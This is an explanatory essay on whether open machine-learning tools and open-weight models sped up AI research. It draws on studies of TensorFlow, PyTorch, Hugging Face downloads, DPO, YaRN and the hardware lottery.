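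The study can't show whether saving programming or saving money mattered more. Furman and Teodoridis believe it was mostly the programming, but concede that newcomers might not have experimented at all if they had needed a $10,000 camera. BERT's effect is ambiguous in the same way, because researchers saved computing by using its weights and programming by using the library.

### The missing study of frameworks and libraries

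There appears to be no comparable causal study of how TensorFlow, PyTorch or Transformers affected research output, though a less well-known one may exist.

The closest work on TensorFlow concerns share prices. *Engineering value* (2022) used LinkedIn employment and skills records to identify the firms that stood to gain when TensorFlow's release made people with deep-learning skills easier to find. The release was associated with an increase in a firm's market value of about $11 million for each 1% increase in its AI skills. But between 2014 and 2017, differences in AI skills did not explain changes in how much revenue firms earned from their resources. Investors seem to have expected a benefit that had not yet appeared in sales, and neither market value nor revenue measures how many discoveries were made.

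PyTorch and Transformers would be harder to study because they spread gradually and kept changing. Researchers who adopted PyTorch in its first year were probably not typical of their field, and many had switched from another framework. Comparing users with non-users would mix the effect of the tool with the effects of whatever led people to adopt it.

### Experiments that need the weights

The Kinect results are a reason to look at what kind of research people do with open models, as well as how much. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned any of eight open-weight model families, and found 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights. It also examined 137 papers that used closed models, and found that researchers did almost nothing with those models except send them text and study the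 replies.

Researchers with a model's weights could do much more than those without them. They trained models further on new material, compressed them, combined them and measured how they ran on different hardware. They also fine-tuned models and examined their internal calculations, which the companies behind closed models allow only to a limited extent. Researchers need to examine these calculations to learn, for example, which part of a network stores a fact, because its answers don't show this.

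This is good evidence that open weights make additional kinds of experiment possible, but it doesn't show how many more experiments took place in total. Miller and colleagues deliberately picked papers that needed weights, mostly from among the most cited, and they present the result as a sample of uses, not a census. They also note that the strongest models tend to be closed. A study of the internals of a smaller open model may therefore miss something that only larger models do.

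### From open models to leading laboratories

Research on open models can advance the frontier if the leading laboratories adopt its results. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that they often do, and that companies with closed models benefit from tests, datasets and fine-tuning techniques that volunteers produce. They give the example of lm-eval-harness, a program the volunteer group EleutherAI built to run standard benchmarks, and call it a de facto industry standard. But the paper is about policy and doesn't follow individual techniques from invention to adoption. Three well-documented cases show how such adoption can happen.

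A method called YaRN came from people who wanted LLaMA to read longer texts. LLaMA keeps track of word order by rotating pairs of numbers inside its attention calculation. At position m, pair number i turns through an angle

m × θᵢ

where θᵢ is large for some pairs and tiny for others. The first LLaMA trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens (pieces of text), so at position 8,000 it met angles it had never seen and produced nonsense. In June 2023 a hobbyist who used the name kaiokendev divided every position by four, which squeezed 8,192 positions into the familiar range, and briefly fine-tuned the model with LoRA. Bowen Peng then pointed out on Reddit that this also squeezes the fast-turning pairs, which help the model to tell neighbouring words apart. He proposed stretching the range mainly through the slow pairs. Peng and several colleagues turned the idea into YaRN and tested it on Llama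 2. DeepSeek used YaRN to extend its V3 model from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000 in 2024, and OpenAI used it in its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025.

All of this work depended on having LLaMA's weights, because a user of a closed model can't change how it encodes positions. But Meta's own researchers published the division trick in the same month as kaiokendev, and wrote that they had learned of his version just before releasing theirs. Open weights saved Meta a few days at most on that step. They may have saved the field more time on Peng's refinement, although nobody can say how much.

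Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, simplified the way laboratories teach a model to give answers people like. In the usual method, a laboratory trains one model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that score well. In May 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford showed that a laboratory could skip the separate scoring model and the reinforcement learning. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, they adjust the weights to reduce

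loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)) ] )

π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y, and π₀ is that probability before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Ordinary training code can minimize this loss, which falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one.

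The Stanford group tested DPO on GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia, open-weight models with up to about 6 billion weights. Hugging Face added the method to one of its training libraries within months. Mistral AI used it for a version of Mixtral in December 2023. Meta used it for Llama 3 in 2024 and reported that DPO needed less computing and worked better than the reinforcement-learning method the company had tried. This is a clearer case of open tools leading to a frontier method, since a university group found it on small models and a company with far more chips chose it over the alternative.

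FlashAttention benefited more from open code than from open weights. Ordinary attention compares every token with every other and writes the whole table of scores to a graphics processor's main memory, which is slow. In 2022, Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, wrote a kernel that works through the table in small blocks inside the chip's fast memory and never stores the whole table. The result is the same apart from rounding. They could measure the gain against public implementations of GPT-2, and they trained the model up to three times faster than Hugging Face's version. PyTorch included the kernel in version 2.0 in March 2023, and many users then benefited from it without knowing.

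These cases show that leading companies do adopt methods from outsiders, but not how often, because the list includes only methods that succeeded. It also omits methods that closed laboratories adopted without saying so, or had already found and kept to themselves.

### What would show that the frontier moved faster

A convincing study would need to measure an outcome other than papers or code. This could be algorithmic efficiency, measured each year on a test that does not leak into the training data. The study would compare problems where a good open library or model arrived early with similar problems where it arrived late.

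Suppose the computing needed to reach a fixed score was halving every twelve months on both sets of problems. If, after the release, it began to halve every nine months on the first set but still took twelve on the second, that would be reasonable evidence that the release sped up discovery. The study would also have to check that researchers hadn't moved from the second set to the first. Such a move would slow progress on the second set and make the release look more useful to the field as a whole than it was.

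Companies also tend to publish tools when many people are already interested in the problem, so progress might have sped up without the release. A surprise release like the Kinect driver avoids this difficulty. The LLaMA leak was also a surprise, but it came amid the excitement over ChatGPT, which might have sped up research anyway.

Finally, the comparison would have to include what the leading laboratories could do in private. Google's engineers were using TensorFlow before its public release, so all Google gained from the release was other people's ideas and improvements. To measure how much those contributions helped, researchers would need to know when each laboratory first had a given method working, as well as when the method first appeared in public. Only the laboratories know when they first had a method working, and they rarely publish those dates.

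## How much of this use only spreads existing capabilities?

Most people who download a pretrained model are probably not trying to discover anything. A bank that fine-tunes BERT to sort customer complaints gets a useful program, but researchers already knew that BERT could classify text. A sceptic can argue from such examples that users of model libraries mostly adapt or deploy other people's discoveries, while the leading laboratories rely heavily on their own software. If so, better public libraries would do a lot to spread existing capabilities but little to advance frontier research.

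### What people upload

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the public records of the 1.86 million models on the Hugging Face hub in mid-2025. Uploaders can declare which model theirs came from, and the researchers joined these declarations into family trees. They counted 191,072 links from a model to a fine-tuned version of it, equal to about 10% of the number of models on the hub. The true share must be higher, because many uploaders declare nothing. About a third of the models have no model card, where uploaders normally name the parent model.

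The count also leaves out three other kinds of copy. A quantised copy stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. An adapter is a small add-on, such as the thin matrices that LoRA trains, and a merge combines the weights of several models. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) reports 3.02 million links to parent models, of all kinds, in a July 2025 snapshot of about the same size. That is 1.6 links per model, which is oddly high because only merges have more than one parent and merges are rare. Perhaps the hub's records list many links twice. No reliable breakdown of the whole hub into original models, fine-tuned models, quantised copies and merges seems to exist.

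The family trees give a better idea of what people do with a model, and most of it looks like adaptation. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants. Of the 18 that came directly from IBM's model, five were fine-tuned versions and 13 were quantised copies. In about 77% of the parent-child pairs that Laufer and colleagues examined across the hub, both models have the same declared task. The child's model card is on average half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

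People also build on each other's changes. The counts in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* imply that about one in five fine-tuned models started from a model that was itself fine-tuned. Some lineages are nearly 40 generations long, though that many rounds of adjustment don't necessarily produce a discovery.

The hub keeps growing. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) reports 2,556,240 model records retrieved on 3 February 2026, over a third more than Laufer and colleagues found about seven months earlier.

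### What people download

Downloads are a better guide to usage, since anyone can upload a model that nobody else wants. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads. This removed more than half of the models but only 2.4% of the downloads.

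They then listed the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Because many models appeared in more than one week, the lists contained only 2,875 different models. These made up about 0.15% of the hub but accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face (2026) attributes the same 49.6% to 200 models, which looks like a misreading of this method.

Paid annotators recorded how developers had made each of the 2,875 models. Quantised models made up almost none of the group's downloads up to 2022, but 12.2% in 2025. The share for models that used LoRA or a similar method rose from 0.7% to 8.8%, while merged models made up only 1.3% in 2025. These categories overlap, so their sum is not the total share of copies.

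Copies are more prominent among new models. Three groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, received over 22% of the downloads of models less than a year old. They mainly repackage other developers' models, for example to run on a laptop. This is useful, but nearly all of a repackaged model's capability comes from the original developer.

Most downloaded models are also small. The median size in 2025 was 406 million weights, not much larger than BERT-large, though a few very large models raised the average to 20.8 billion. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's figures up to August 2026, no model from that year had reached the 25 most downloaded.

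### Why these counts do not measure research

Much of the download traffic comes from automated programs. For example, vLLM's developers have an automatic test that downloads OPT-125M, a small model Meta released in 2022 that hardly anyone uses for anything else. Longpre and colleagues think such programs inflate the counts for old models so much that, for many purposes, they ignore downloads made more than a year after a model's creation. Download counts can also understate the use of models in large deployments because, as *The ATOM Report* (2026) points out, a company may download a model once, keep its own copy and serve it to any number of customers.

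A model's popularity also seems to depend on how it is presented. *Learning From the Best* (2026) trained a program to predict which models on the hub are popular, and the length of a model's documentation was the best predictor. Good documentation may attract users, or developers may write more of it for models they expect to be popular. Either way, the most downloaded model need not be the most scientifically important.

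*The ATOM Report* finds that downloads correlate strongly with the other available measures of use, so they probably show roughly which models people use, but not what people use them for. A researcher who spends a year studying how a model stores facts adds one download and perhaps no new model to the counts, while someone who converts the same model into ten formats adds ten models in an afternoon.

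A derived model can also involve research. The network in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* includes Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, which descends from an image model by Google and a language model by Alibaba. Nvidia's researchers built it to study how a model can understand long videos. It counts as a derivative in the network, just as a quantised copy does.

The hub studies make it very likely that most use is adaptation or deployment, but they don't give a percentage. A percentage wouldn't settle how much libraries help research anyway, because that depends on the total amount of research people do with them, which can be large even if it is a small share of all use. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025, so if only 1% of them did original research, that would still be 130,000 people.

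### What the leading laboratories run

Much less evidence supports the claim about internal software, and most of it comes from brief statements by the laboratories. Google built TensorFlow for its own staff before releasing it. According to its 2023 report on the first Gemini models, it trained them using JAX and Pathways, a system Google developed to coordinate large numbers of its own chips. DeepSeek's 2024 report on its V3 model describes HAI-LLM, a training system that the company's engineers wrote. OpenAI announced in 2020 that it would standardise on PyTorch, but it hasn't published the programs that train its GPT models.

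Given these statements, the largest training runs probably use private code for the model and for dividing the work among chips, so the Transformers library probably contributes little to them directly. But the private code often depends on public code. DeepSeek said in April 2025 that its training system relies on PyTorch, and that the engine that serves its models began as an early copy of vLLM, which its engineers had since changed heavily. JAX is also public.

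Laboratories therefore rely on a mix of public and private tools. Outsiders can't tell how much of a laboratory's software is its own, or how much longer its engineers would have taken without the public part. For example, a laboratory could write 95% of its code privately and still lose a year if it had to replace PyTorch.

### TensorFlow and the value of companies

*Engineering value*, a stock market study by the economist Daniel Rock, gives better evidence that a free tool can help spread AI through business. When Google released TensorFlow, it said it expected the tool to have "an even bigger impact outside Google" (Snyder, 2015). Rock tested whether investors agreed. His main estimate, mentioned in the previous section, was that a firm's market value rose by about $11 million for each 1% increase in its AI skills.

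Rock expected the gain to go to companies that already had data, projects and managers ready for newly trained staff. He couldn't observe those assets directly, so he used employees' AI skills as a proxy. His LinkedIn records covered over 180 million jobs and 52 million skills.

Rock used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups change around an event. If firms with many AI skills gained $5 billion in value after TensorFlow's release while similar firms with few gained $3 billion, he would attribute the extra $2 billion to the release. The comparison is fair only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the release. To make this assumption more plausible, he controlled for permanent differences between firms and for their other technical skills. He also ran the same test on related skills that TensorFlow should not have affected, and found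 no similar response.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. For firms in the third and fourth fifths of the ranking by AI skills, Rock estimates a gain of nearly $3.3 million for each additional 1%, less than a third of the headline figure of $11 million. Another method, which uses a weighted mixture of firms as a closer comparison group, gives a gain of about $14 billion for a firm that had deep-learning staff at the time of the release. That is hard to reconcile with the headline figure, which implies a gain of only about $2.5 billion even for a firm with ten times the AI skills of its comparison firm.

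Some of the gain may also have had other causes. Several large technology companies released deep-learning software in the same period, and investors were growing more enthusiastic about AI. The firms with the most AI staff in 2015 were not typical companies, and controls for other skills may not capture every difference.

Since productivity had not risen and firms had not rapidly built up new AI assets, Rock thinks TensorFlow's release made their existing assets more valuable. Investors would have had the same reason to pay more for these firms even if nobody outside Google had ever made a discovery with TensorFlow.

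### The four-month lag

The gap between the best open-weight and closed models might suggest how quickly open tools spread frontier capabilities. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured this gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score.

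They estimated that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best model of any kind. For each day, they looked for the most recent date on which that day's best open-weight model could plausibly have matched the best model of any kind. They recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples.

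That test is lenient, and if the open model's own score had to be higher, the lag would be six months. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. On any given day, the best open model was on average 8 points behind, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other measures give similar or longer lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Edwards and Emberson warn that their figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and laboratories sometimes hold back their strongest models.

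The lag has several possible causes besides good libraries, including published research. A company that reads how a competitor solved a problem can skip the experiments that failed, and even an announcement without details shows that the problem can be solved.

A developer can also train its model on answers from a stronger one, a practice called distillation. In January 2025 DeepSeek took an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion weights and fine-tuned it on examples generated mostly by R1, DeepSeek's own much larger model. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems in a school mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the same Alibaba model, the resulting model solved 47%. Both the company and the starting model were the same, so better tools are unlikely to explain the difference.

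The available estimates suggest that companies releasing open weights don't need as much computing power as the leaders to come close to their models' performance, though they may still have a lot. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 in January 2026. It estimates that GPT-5, which scored 150 the previous August, took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many, but calls this figure speculative. If it is roughly right, Moonshot came close to a model less than six months old with a small fraction of the training compute. More efficient algorithms, distillation or better data could each explain this, and the estimates leave out the compute spent on experiments.

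Libraries and frameworks probably help the followers somewhat, since a company with fewer engineers gains more from code it doesn't have to write. But the leaders can use the same public code, so that code alone doesn't explain why the gap is short. Epoch AI earlier estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The increase to four months is too small to show that the libraries have stopped helping, but it doesn't support the idea that better libraries are closing the gap.

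### How wider use can help research

Wider use can help researchers, although sceptics treat diffusion and research as alternatives. Users find faults, test claims, learn skills and pay for products. There is some evidence for each of these, but its quality is very uneven.

The evidence on faults consists mainly of individual cases. In October 2024 developers at Unsloth, a small company that makes software for fine-tuning, publicised an error in how Transformers trained models. When a graphics processor can't hold a whole batch of examples, the program splits the batch into parts and combines the results, which should give the same answer as one large batch. Transformers averaged the error within each part, then averaged those averages. If one part had 100 tokens with an average error of 3 and another had 300 tokens with an average error of 1, the correct average would be

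(100 × 3 + 300 × 1) / 400 = 1.5

but the library would have calculated (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. It gave the tokens in the smaller part too much influence on the training. Hugging Face issued a fix within days, and researchers who used this feature benefited along with everyone else. How many published results the error had affected is unknown.

Google also benefited from outside help, according to Rajat Monga, who led its TensorFlow team. Digital Tonto quotes him as saying that the software had become faster and more flexible since the release, and that working with outside researchers gave Google new ideas. Monga had an interest in presenting the release as a success, and he didn't say which ideas these were or whether Google would have had them anyway.

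Independent evaluation has clearer effects, because a test can show that a claim is wrong. In September 2024 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer announced Reflection 70B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama, and called it the best open model in the world. Testers who downloaded the weights couldn't reproduce the scores, and within days few people believed them. Such tests can save other researchers from pursuing a method that doesn't work. Evaluators can also test closed models through a paid service, but with downloaded weights they know exactly which model they tested and can repeat the test years later. Nobody seems to have measured how much research time these checks save.

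The best evidence concerns newcomers. The strongest study, by Furman and Teodoridis, covers the Kinect rather than AI libraries. It found that the Kinect brought new people into motion-sensing research, including some who were publishing for the first time. Rock reports that the number of people listing AI skills on LinkedIn rose rapidly after TensorFlow's release, but listing a skill is easy, and many of these people probably went on to build products. Longpre and colleagues found that models from unaffiliated individuals accounted for about 17% of downloads up to 2022 and 39% in 2025. Many of these models were adapters that make an image generator draw in a particular style. Wider access has clearly produced more people who can modify a model, but how many of them later do frontier research is unknown.

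Revenue could matter more than any of this, since AI companies spend part of their income on research and the chips it needs. But most of that income comes from closed models. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, which found that closed models accounted for 80% of use and 95% of revenue. Customers of closed models usually send text to a company's server and don't need a model library. Open models may reduce the money for research at the leading laboratories, because a business that can run a free model has less reason to pay for a closed one.

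## Do programming tools decide which ideas researchers try?

Open tools may also change the direction of research. If one idea takes an afternoon to program and another takes two months of specialist work, researchers will probably try the first more often, even when the second is more promising. The effect is hard to measure because people rarely write papers about experiments they chose not to run. But frameworks make some calculations much easier to program than others, so researchers can see which ideas they make easier to try.

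### How a framework works out derivatives

Training a model requires a derivative for every weight, which is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes. Before frameworks automated this, researchers put considerable effort into deriving the formulas for a new model by hand, according to *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015).

Take a model with a single weight w, which multiplies its input x. Suppose x is 3 and the right answer is 5. The error L takes three steps to calculate:

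a = w × x
b = a − 5
L = b²

If w is 2, then a is 6, b is 1 and L is 1. The framework runs these steps and keeps a record of them, then works through the record backwards with a built-in rule for each elementary operation. The rule for squaring gives 2b, so L changes twice as fast as b. Subtracting a constant has no effect on the rate, so b changes exactly as fast as a. The rule for multiplication gives x, so a changes three times as fast as w. The chain rule of calculus multiplies these rates together:

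dL/dw = 2 × 1 × 3 = 6

Raising w by 0.01 should therefore raise the error by about 0.06, and the exact increase is 0.0609. Training would lower w a little and repeat the process.

The same method works for a network with millions of steps. One backward pass gives the derivative for every weight and takes only a few times as long as running the model. The obvious alternative, changing each weight slightly in turn and rerunning the model, would take about 340 million runs for BERT-large.

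Neubig, Dyer and colleagues (2017), in *DyNet*, call automatic differentiation arguably the most important way frameworks save labour. Every change to a model also changes its derivatives, and the two easily get out of step when a programmer maintains both by hand. With automatic differentiation, the programmer changes only the model. This makes almost any new idea easier to try, as long as the framework can record the steps of the computation.

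### Declaring a graph or running the code

Early TensorFlow and PyTorch made this record at different times. In early TensorFlow, the programmer first described the whole calculation as a graph, a network of operations and the connections between them. Leaving out the lines that create w and set it to 2, the example looks like this:

```
x = tf.placeholder(tf.float32)
loss = (w * x - 5.0) ** 2
gradient = tf.gradients(loss, w)
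session.run(gradient, {x: 3.0})
```

The second line doesn't calculate anything. It adds operations to the graph, and numbers appear only when the last line runs it. PyTorch, which Facebook released in 2016, does each calculation immediately:

```
x = torch.tensor(3.0)
loss = (w * x - 5.0) ** 2
loss.backward()
print(w.grad)
```

Here the second line produces 1. PyTorch makes a new record each time the code runs, `backward` goes through that record in reverse, and the last line prints 6.

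When a program declares the graph first, the framework can look for faster ways to carry out the whole calculation and spread it over several chips, and it needs to do this preparation only once. Neubig and colleagues say that so many libraries chose this design for these reasons. But a programmer who prints `loss` in early TensorFlow sees the description of an operation, not its value. Some mistakes appear only when the graph runs, far from the line that caused them. Python's ordinary loops and conditions also take effect only while the program is building the graph, so a model whose steps depend on the data needs special graph versions of them.

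That is a particular problem for tree-shaped networks, which combine the words of a sentence in the order its grammar suggests. For "the film was not good", such a network might combine "not" with "good", add "was", separately combine "the" with "film", and then join the two halves. It uses the same small network, with the same weights, for every combination. In PyTorch this takes a short function that calls itself:

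```
def encode(node):
    if node.is_word:
        return embed(node.word)
    return combine(encode(node.left), encode(node.right))
```

In early TensorFlow, a tree-shaped neural network needed a separate graph for each tree shape. If every step joins two parts, a ten-word sentence can have 4,862 different shapes and a 20-word sentence nearly 1.8 billion. In *Deep Learning with Dynamic Computation Graphs*, Looks, Herreshoff and colleagues (2017) wrote that building a new graph for each sentence was too slow to be practical, and that most practitioners avoided such networks "for implementation reasons". This is unusually direct testimony that tools discouraged an idea, but the researchers were introducing a remedy and had not counted the practitioners.

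Their remedy was TensorFlow Fold, an add-on from Google. It collects all the combinations at the lowest level of many trees and sends them to the chip together, then does the same for the next level. This lets a single fixed graph with a loop handle any set of trees. In a test with random trees, a graphics processor handled them up to about 120 times faster this way than one at a time. But the programmer had to describe the model in Fold's special-purpose language.

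DyNet, another framework, needed only ordinary Python. It builds a new graph for each input as the code runs, but calculates nothing until the program asks for a result. *On-the-fly Operation Batching in Dynamic Computation Graphs* (2017) reports that DyNet could group the operations automatically. The paper also reports that, for batches of up to 64 trees, DyNet handled more trees per second on an ordinary processor than Fold did on a graphics processor.

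Fold could not express some tree networks because it required the shape of the tree before the calculation began. *Improving the Expressiveness of Deep Learning Frameworks with Recursion* (2018) describes one such network, which generates a tree from the top down and determines after each node whether to add more branches. In PyTorch, a programmer can write that decision as an ordinary `if` statement.

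However, tree networks are older than both frameworks. Even the Tree-LSTM came eight months before TensorFlow's release. Tai, Socher and Manning (2015) wrote it in Torch and reported in *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks* that it beat all existing systems on two language tasks. The tools mattered more to anyone who later wanted to build on the idea in TensorFlow.

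### How researchers moved to PyTorch

PyTorch's designers write that they would give up 10% of its speed to make it much simpler to use, but not 100% (Paszke, Lerer and colleagues, 2019, *PyTorch*). They kept the loss small by writing the core in C++ and letting Python run ahead of the graphics processor, so that the next operations are already queued when the current one finishes.

Researchers switched quickly from TensorFlow to PyTorch. PyTorch appeared in 296 submissions to ICLR 2019, a leading machine-learning conference, and that year it was the most used deep-learning library at every major conference in the field, according to *Machine Learning in Python* (2020). Several practitioners told Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell that they had moved to PyTorch because they found TensorFlow's graphs counter-intuitive. Google made immediate execution the default in TensorFlow 2.0, released in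 September 2019. By June 2022, 7% of the public code for papers used TensorFlow and 62% used PyTorch.

In January 2020 OpenAI, a company with many engineers, announced that it would standardise on PyTorch and said the change had cut the time it took to try an idea in generative modelling from weeks to days. That would be a very large effect if it were typical, but OpenAI didn't say which ideas it meant, or how much of the gain came from replacing old code that it would have had to rewrite anyway.

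### The hardware lottery

Below a framework are kernels and compilers, and below those are the chips. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that all these layers have often determined which ideas succeed. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had the basic training method by the 1970s and were using it on image networks by 1989, but most of the field did not accept deep networks until the 2010s. She attributes much of the delay to ordinary processors, which are slow at the large matrix multiplications that these networks need. Graphics processors, developed for video games and film, turned out to handle them well. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats.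 A year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

Software also affected which ideas researchers tried. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually learned LISP or Prolog, which were well suited to programs that apply logical rules. Neural networks were awkward to write in either, and people who worked on them mostly used low-level languages such as C++. Good software for neural networks began to appear only around 2002.

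The history shows that unsuitable tools can hold an idea back for a long time, but it doesn't show by how much. Neural networks in 1989 also lacked large collections of labelled images, so faster chips alone might not have been enough. We recognise that the hardware lottery held neural networks back because they eventually succeeded. If bad tools had permanently stopped a good idea, it would look the same to us as a bad idea. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

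Hooker expected the problem to get worse as chips became more specialised. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers build for calculations they know customers will still need. Ideas that many researchers already want to use will probably get hardware support eventually. For example, setting individual weights in a network to zero should save computation, but a chip that multiplies whole blocks of numbers still multiplies the zeros. Hooker predicted that chip designers would fix this because so many people wanted it, and she worried more about ideas that nobody uses yet.

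### Capsule networks

Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, give a more detailed example from their own work at Google. They were trying to run capsule networks, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had proposed as an improvement on ordinary image networks. A unit in an ordinary network outputs one number, which roughly measures how strongly a feature such as an eye is present. A capsule outputs several numbers that also describe the feature's position and angle. Each capsule for a part of an object predicts where the whole object should be, and the network gives more weight to predictions that agree.

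Capsules ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but not on graphics processors and TPUs, where frameworks depend on a small set of kernels that specialists have tuned by hand. None of those kernels suited capsules. The easiest and fastest solution was to build capsules out of operations that TensorFlow and PyTorch already had, but this meant copying and rearranging about 100 times more data than the calculation needed.

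A compiler could generate a new kernel instead. *The Next 700 Accelerated Layers* describes one such compiler, Tensor Comprehensions, which turns a formula close to mathematical notation into code for a graphics processor. After searching for about 17 minutes, it found a kernel that ran faster than a hand-written one. But a full model contains many kernels, and a researcher who changes the formula has to wait again. Compilers could also do badly on familiar calculations. In one of Barham and Isard's tests, on a standard image operation, the code was still too slow by a factor of eight after an hour's search.

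Some researchers describe a "performance cliff", where code runs much more slowly if it uses operations that kernel writers haven't prepared for. According to Georganas (2021), the cliff persists because a researcher who invents an operation usually can't write fast code for it, so a specialist has to rewrite it before anyone can use it or even evaluate it properly. Vendors add a standard kernel later, once the operation has proved important to many people. But a slow operation is less likely to reach that point, because each experiment with it takes longer.

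Barham and Isard found the same circular problem in language design. Programmers would like to refer to the dimensions of their data by name, such as "height", instead of by position. This is hard to offer because existing kernels require data in a fixed order, and kernel writers have little reason to support anything more flexible while no popular framework uses it.

### Deep learning against other kinds of AI

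Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell extend the argument from neural network designs to whole branches of AI. They compare PyTorch with Fast Downward, the most popular open tool for automated planning, which finds a sequence of actions from a starting point to a goal. A PyTorch user can solve most technical problems with one web search. Someone using Fast Downward had to configure the installation by hand, and searches about its bugs usually found nothing. Researchers switched from TensorFlow to PyTorch over smaller annoyances than these, so Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell think such differences also affect which problems people choose.

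Tools that are easy to use also create jobs. Companies can adopt deep learning with little trouble, so they hire people who know it, and students then learn it. In about 2022, the hiring site Indeed listed over 15,000 jobs that mentioned deep learning, 40 that mentioned probabilistic programming (a way of writing models that reason about uncertain quantities) and 8 that mentioned automated planning. These figures would look much the same if companies simply found deep learning more useful. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to judge how the alternatives would have developed with similar resources.

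Deep-learning tools have also helped probabilistic programming, one of deep learning's rivals. Many of its methods need derivatives, so researchers built Pyro on top of PyTorch and NumPyro on top of JAX. This gave them automatic differentiation and fast kernels without having to build either themselves. Planning gained less, because searching through possible actions makes little use of derivatives.

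### What happens when code moves to another chip

In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) tried to measure one part of the problem by testing how well PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX work on Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs.

They listed every function in each framework, about 2,900 for PyTorch, 2,700 for TensorFlow and 1,100 for JAX, and ranked them by how often they appear in a large collection of public Python code. From each ranking they took the 20 most used functions, plus five at random from each tenth. Removing duplicates and functions they couldn't test left 63 to 65 per framework. For each function, they adapted the framework developers' own test to run entirely on one chip, usually an Nvidia T4 or a third-generation TPU. They counted a function as a complete failure if it didn't run, and as a partial failure if only some of its tests ran.

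| Framework | Failed on GPU (partly + wholly) | Failed on TPU (partly + wholly) | Slower on TPU, of functions that ran on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch | 8% (3 + 5) | 44% (27 + 17) | 100% |
| TensorFlow | 22% (8 + 14) | 29% (15 + 14) | 96% |
| JAX | 2% (0 + 2) | 3% (0 + 3) | 8% |

The 44% failure rate for PyTorch on TPUs comes from 28 of 63 functions, so the true share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. Popular functions did no better than obscure ones. Of PyTorch's 20 most used functions, 46% failed at least partly on the TPU. The most common cause was that nobody had written a kernel for the operation on that chip. In other cases the chip didn't support the type of number in the test, or its lower precision produced a different answer from the expected one. Failure rates were almost the same on the T4 and the A100, a newer Nvidia chip.

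Of the 43 PyTorch functions that Mince and colleagues could time on both a GPU and a TPU, 35 were more than ten times slower on the TPU. The largest slowdown was in a function that works out the sorted order of a list, which took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long. In JAX, by contrast, 56 of 61 functions were faster on the TPU. Google designed JAX around XLA, the compiler that TPUs use, while PyTorch's support for XLA came later and in a separate package.

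The slowdowns probably make the problem look worse than it is. A TPU program must be recompiled whenever the size of its input changes, and compiling and moving data may take up most of a short test. This overhead matters much less in a training run that lasts for days. PyTorch's two-dimensional convolution, which takes up much of an image network's running time, was only about 1.5 times slower on the TPU.

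A test of separate functions also can't show how much research the field has lost. Some of the failures involve unusual number types that a researcher might never need, and others have an easy substitute. More importantly, researchers who use PyTorch can stay on Nvidia's chips, where 92% of the functions passed every test. They lose something only if their idea would have worked much better on a TPU, or if they can't get Nvidia's chips. The study is good evidence that changing chips is difficult, which hurts companies trying to compete with Nvidia. To show that the difficulty has also led to lost ideas, someone would have to find projects that researchers dropped because of it.

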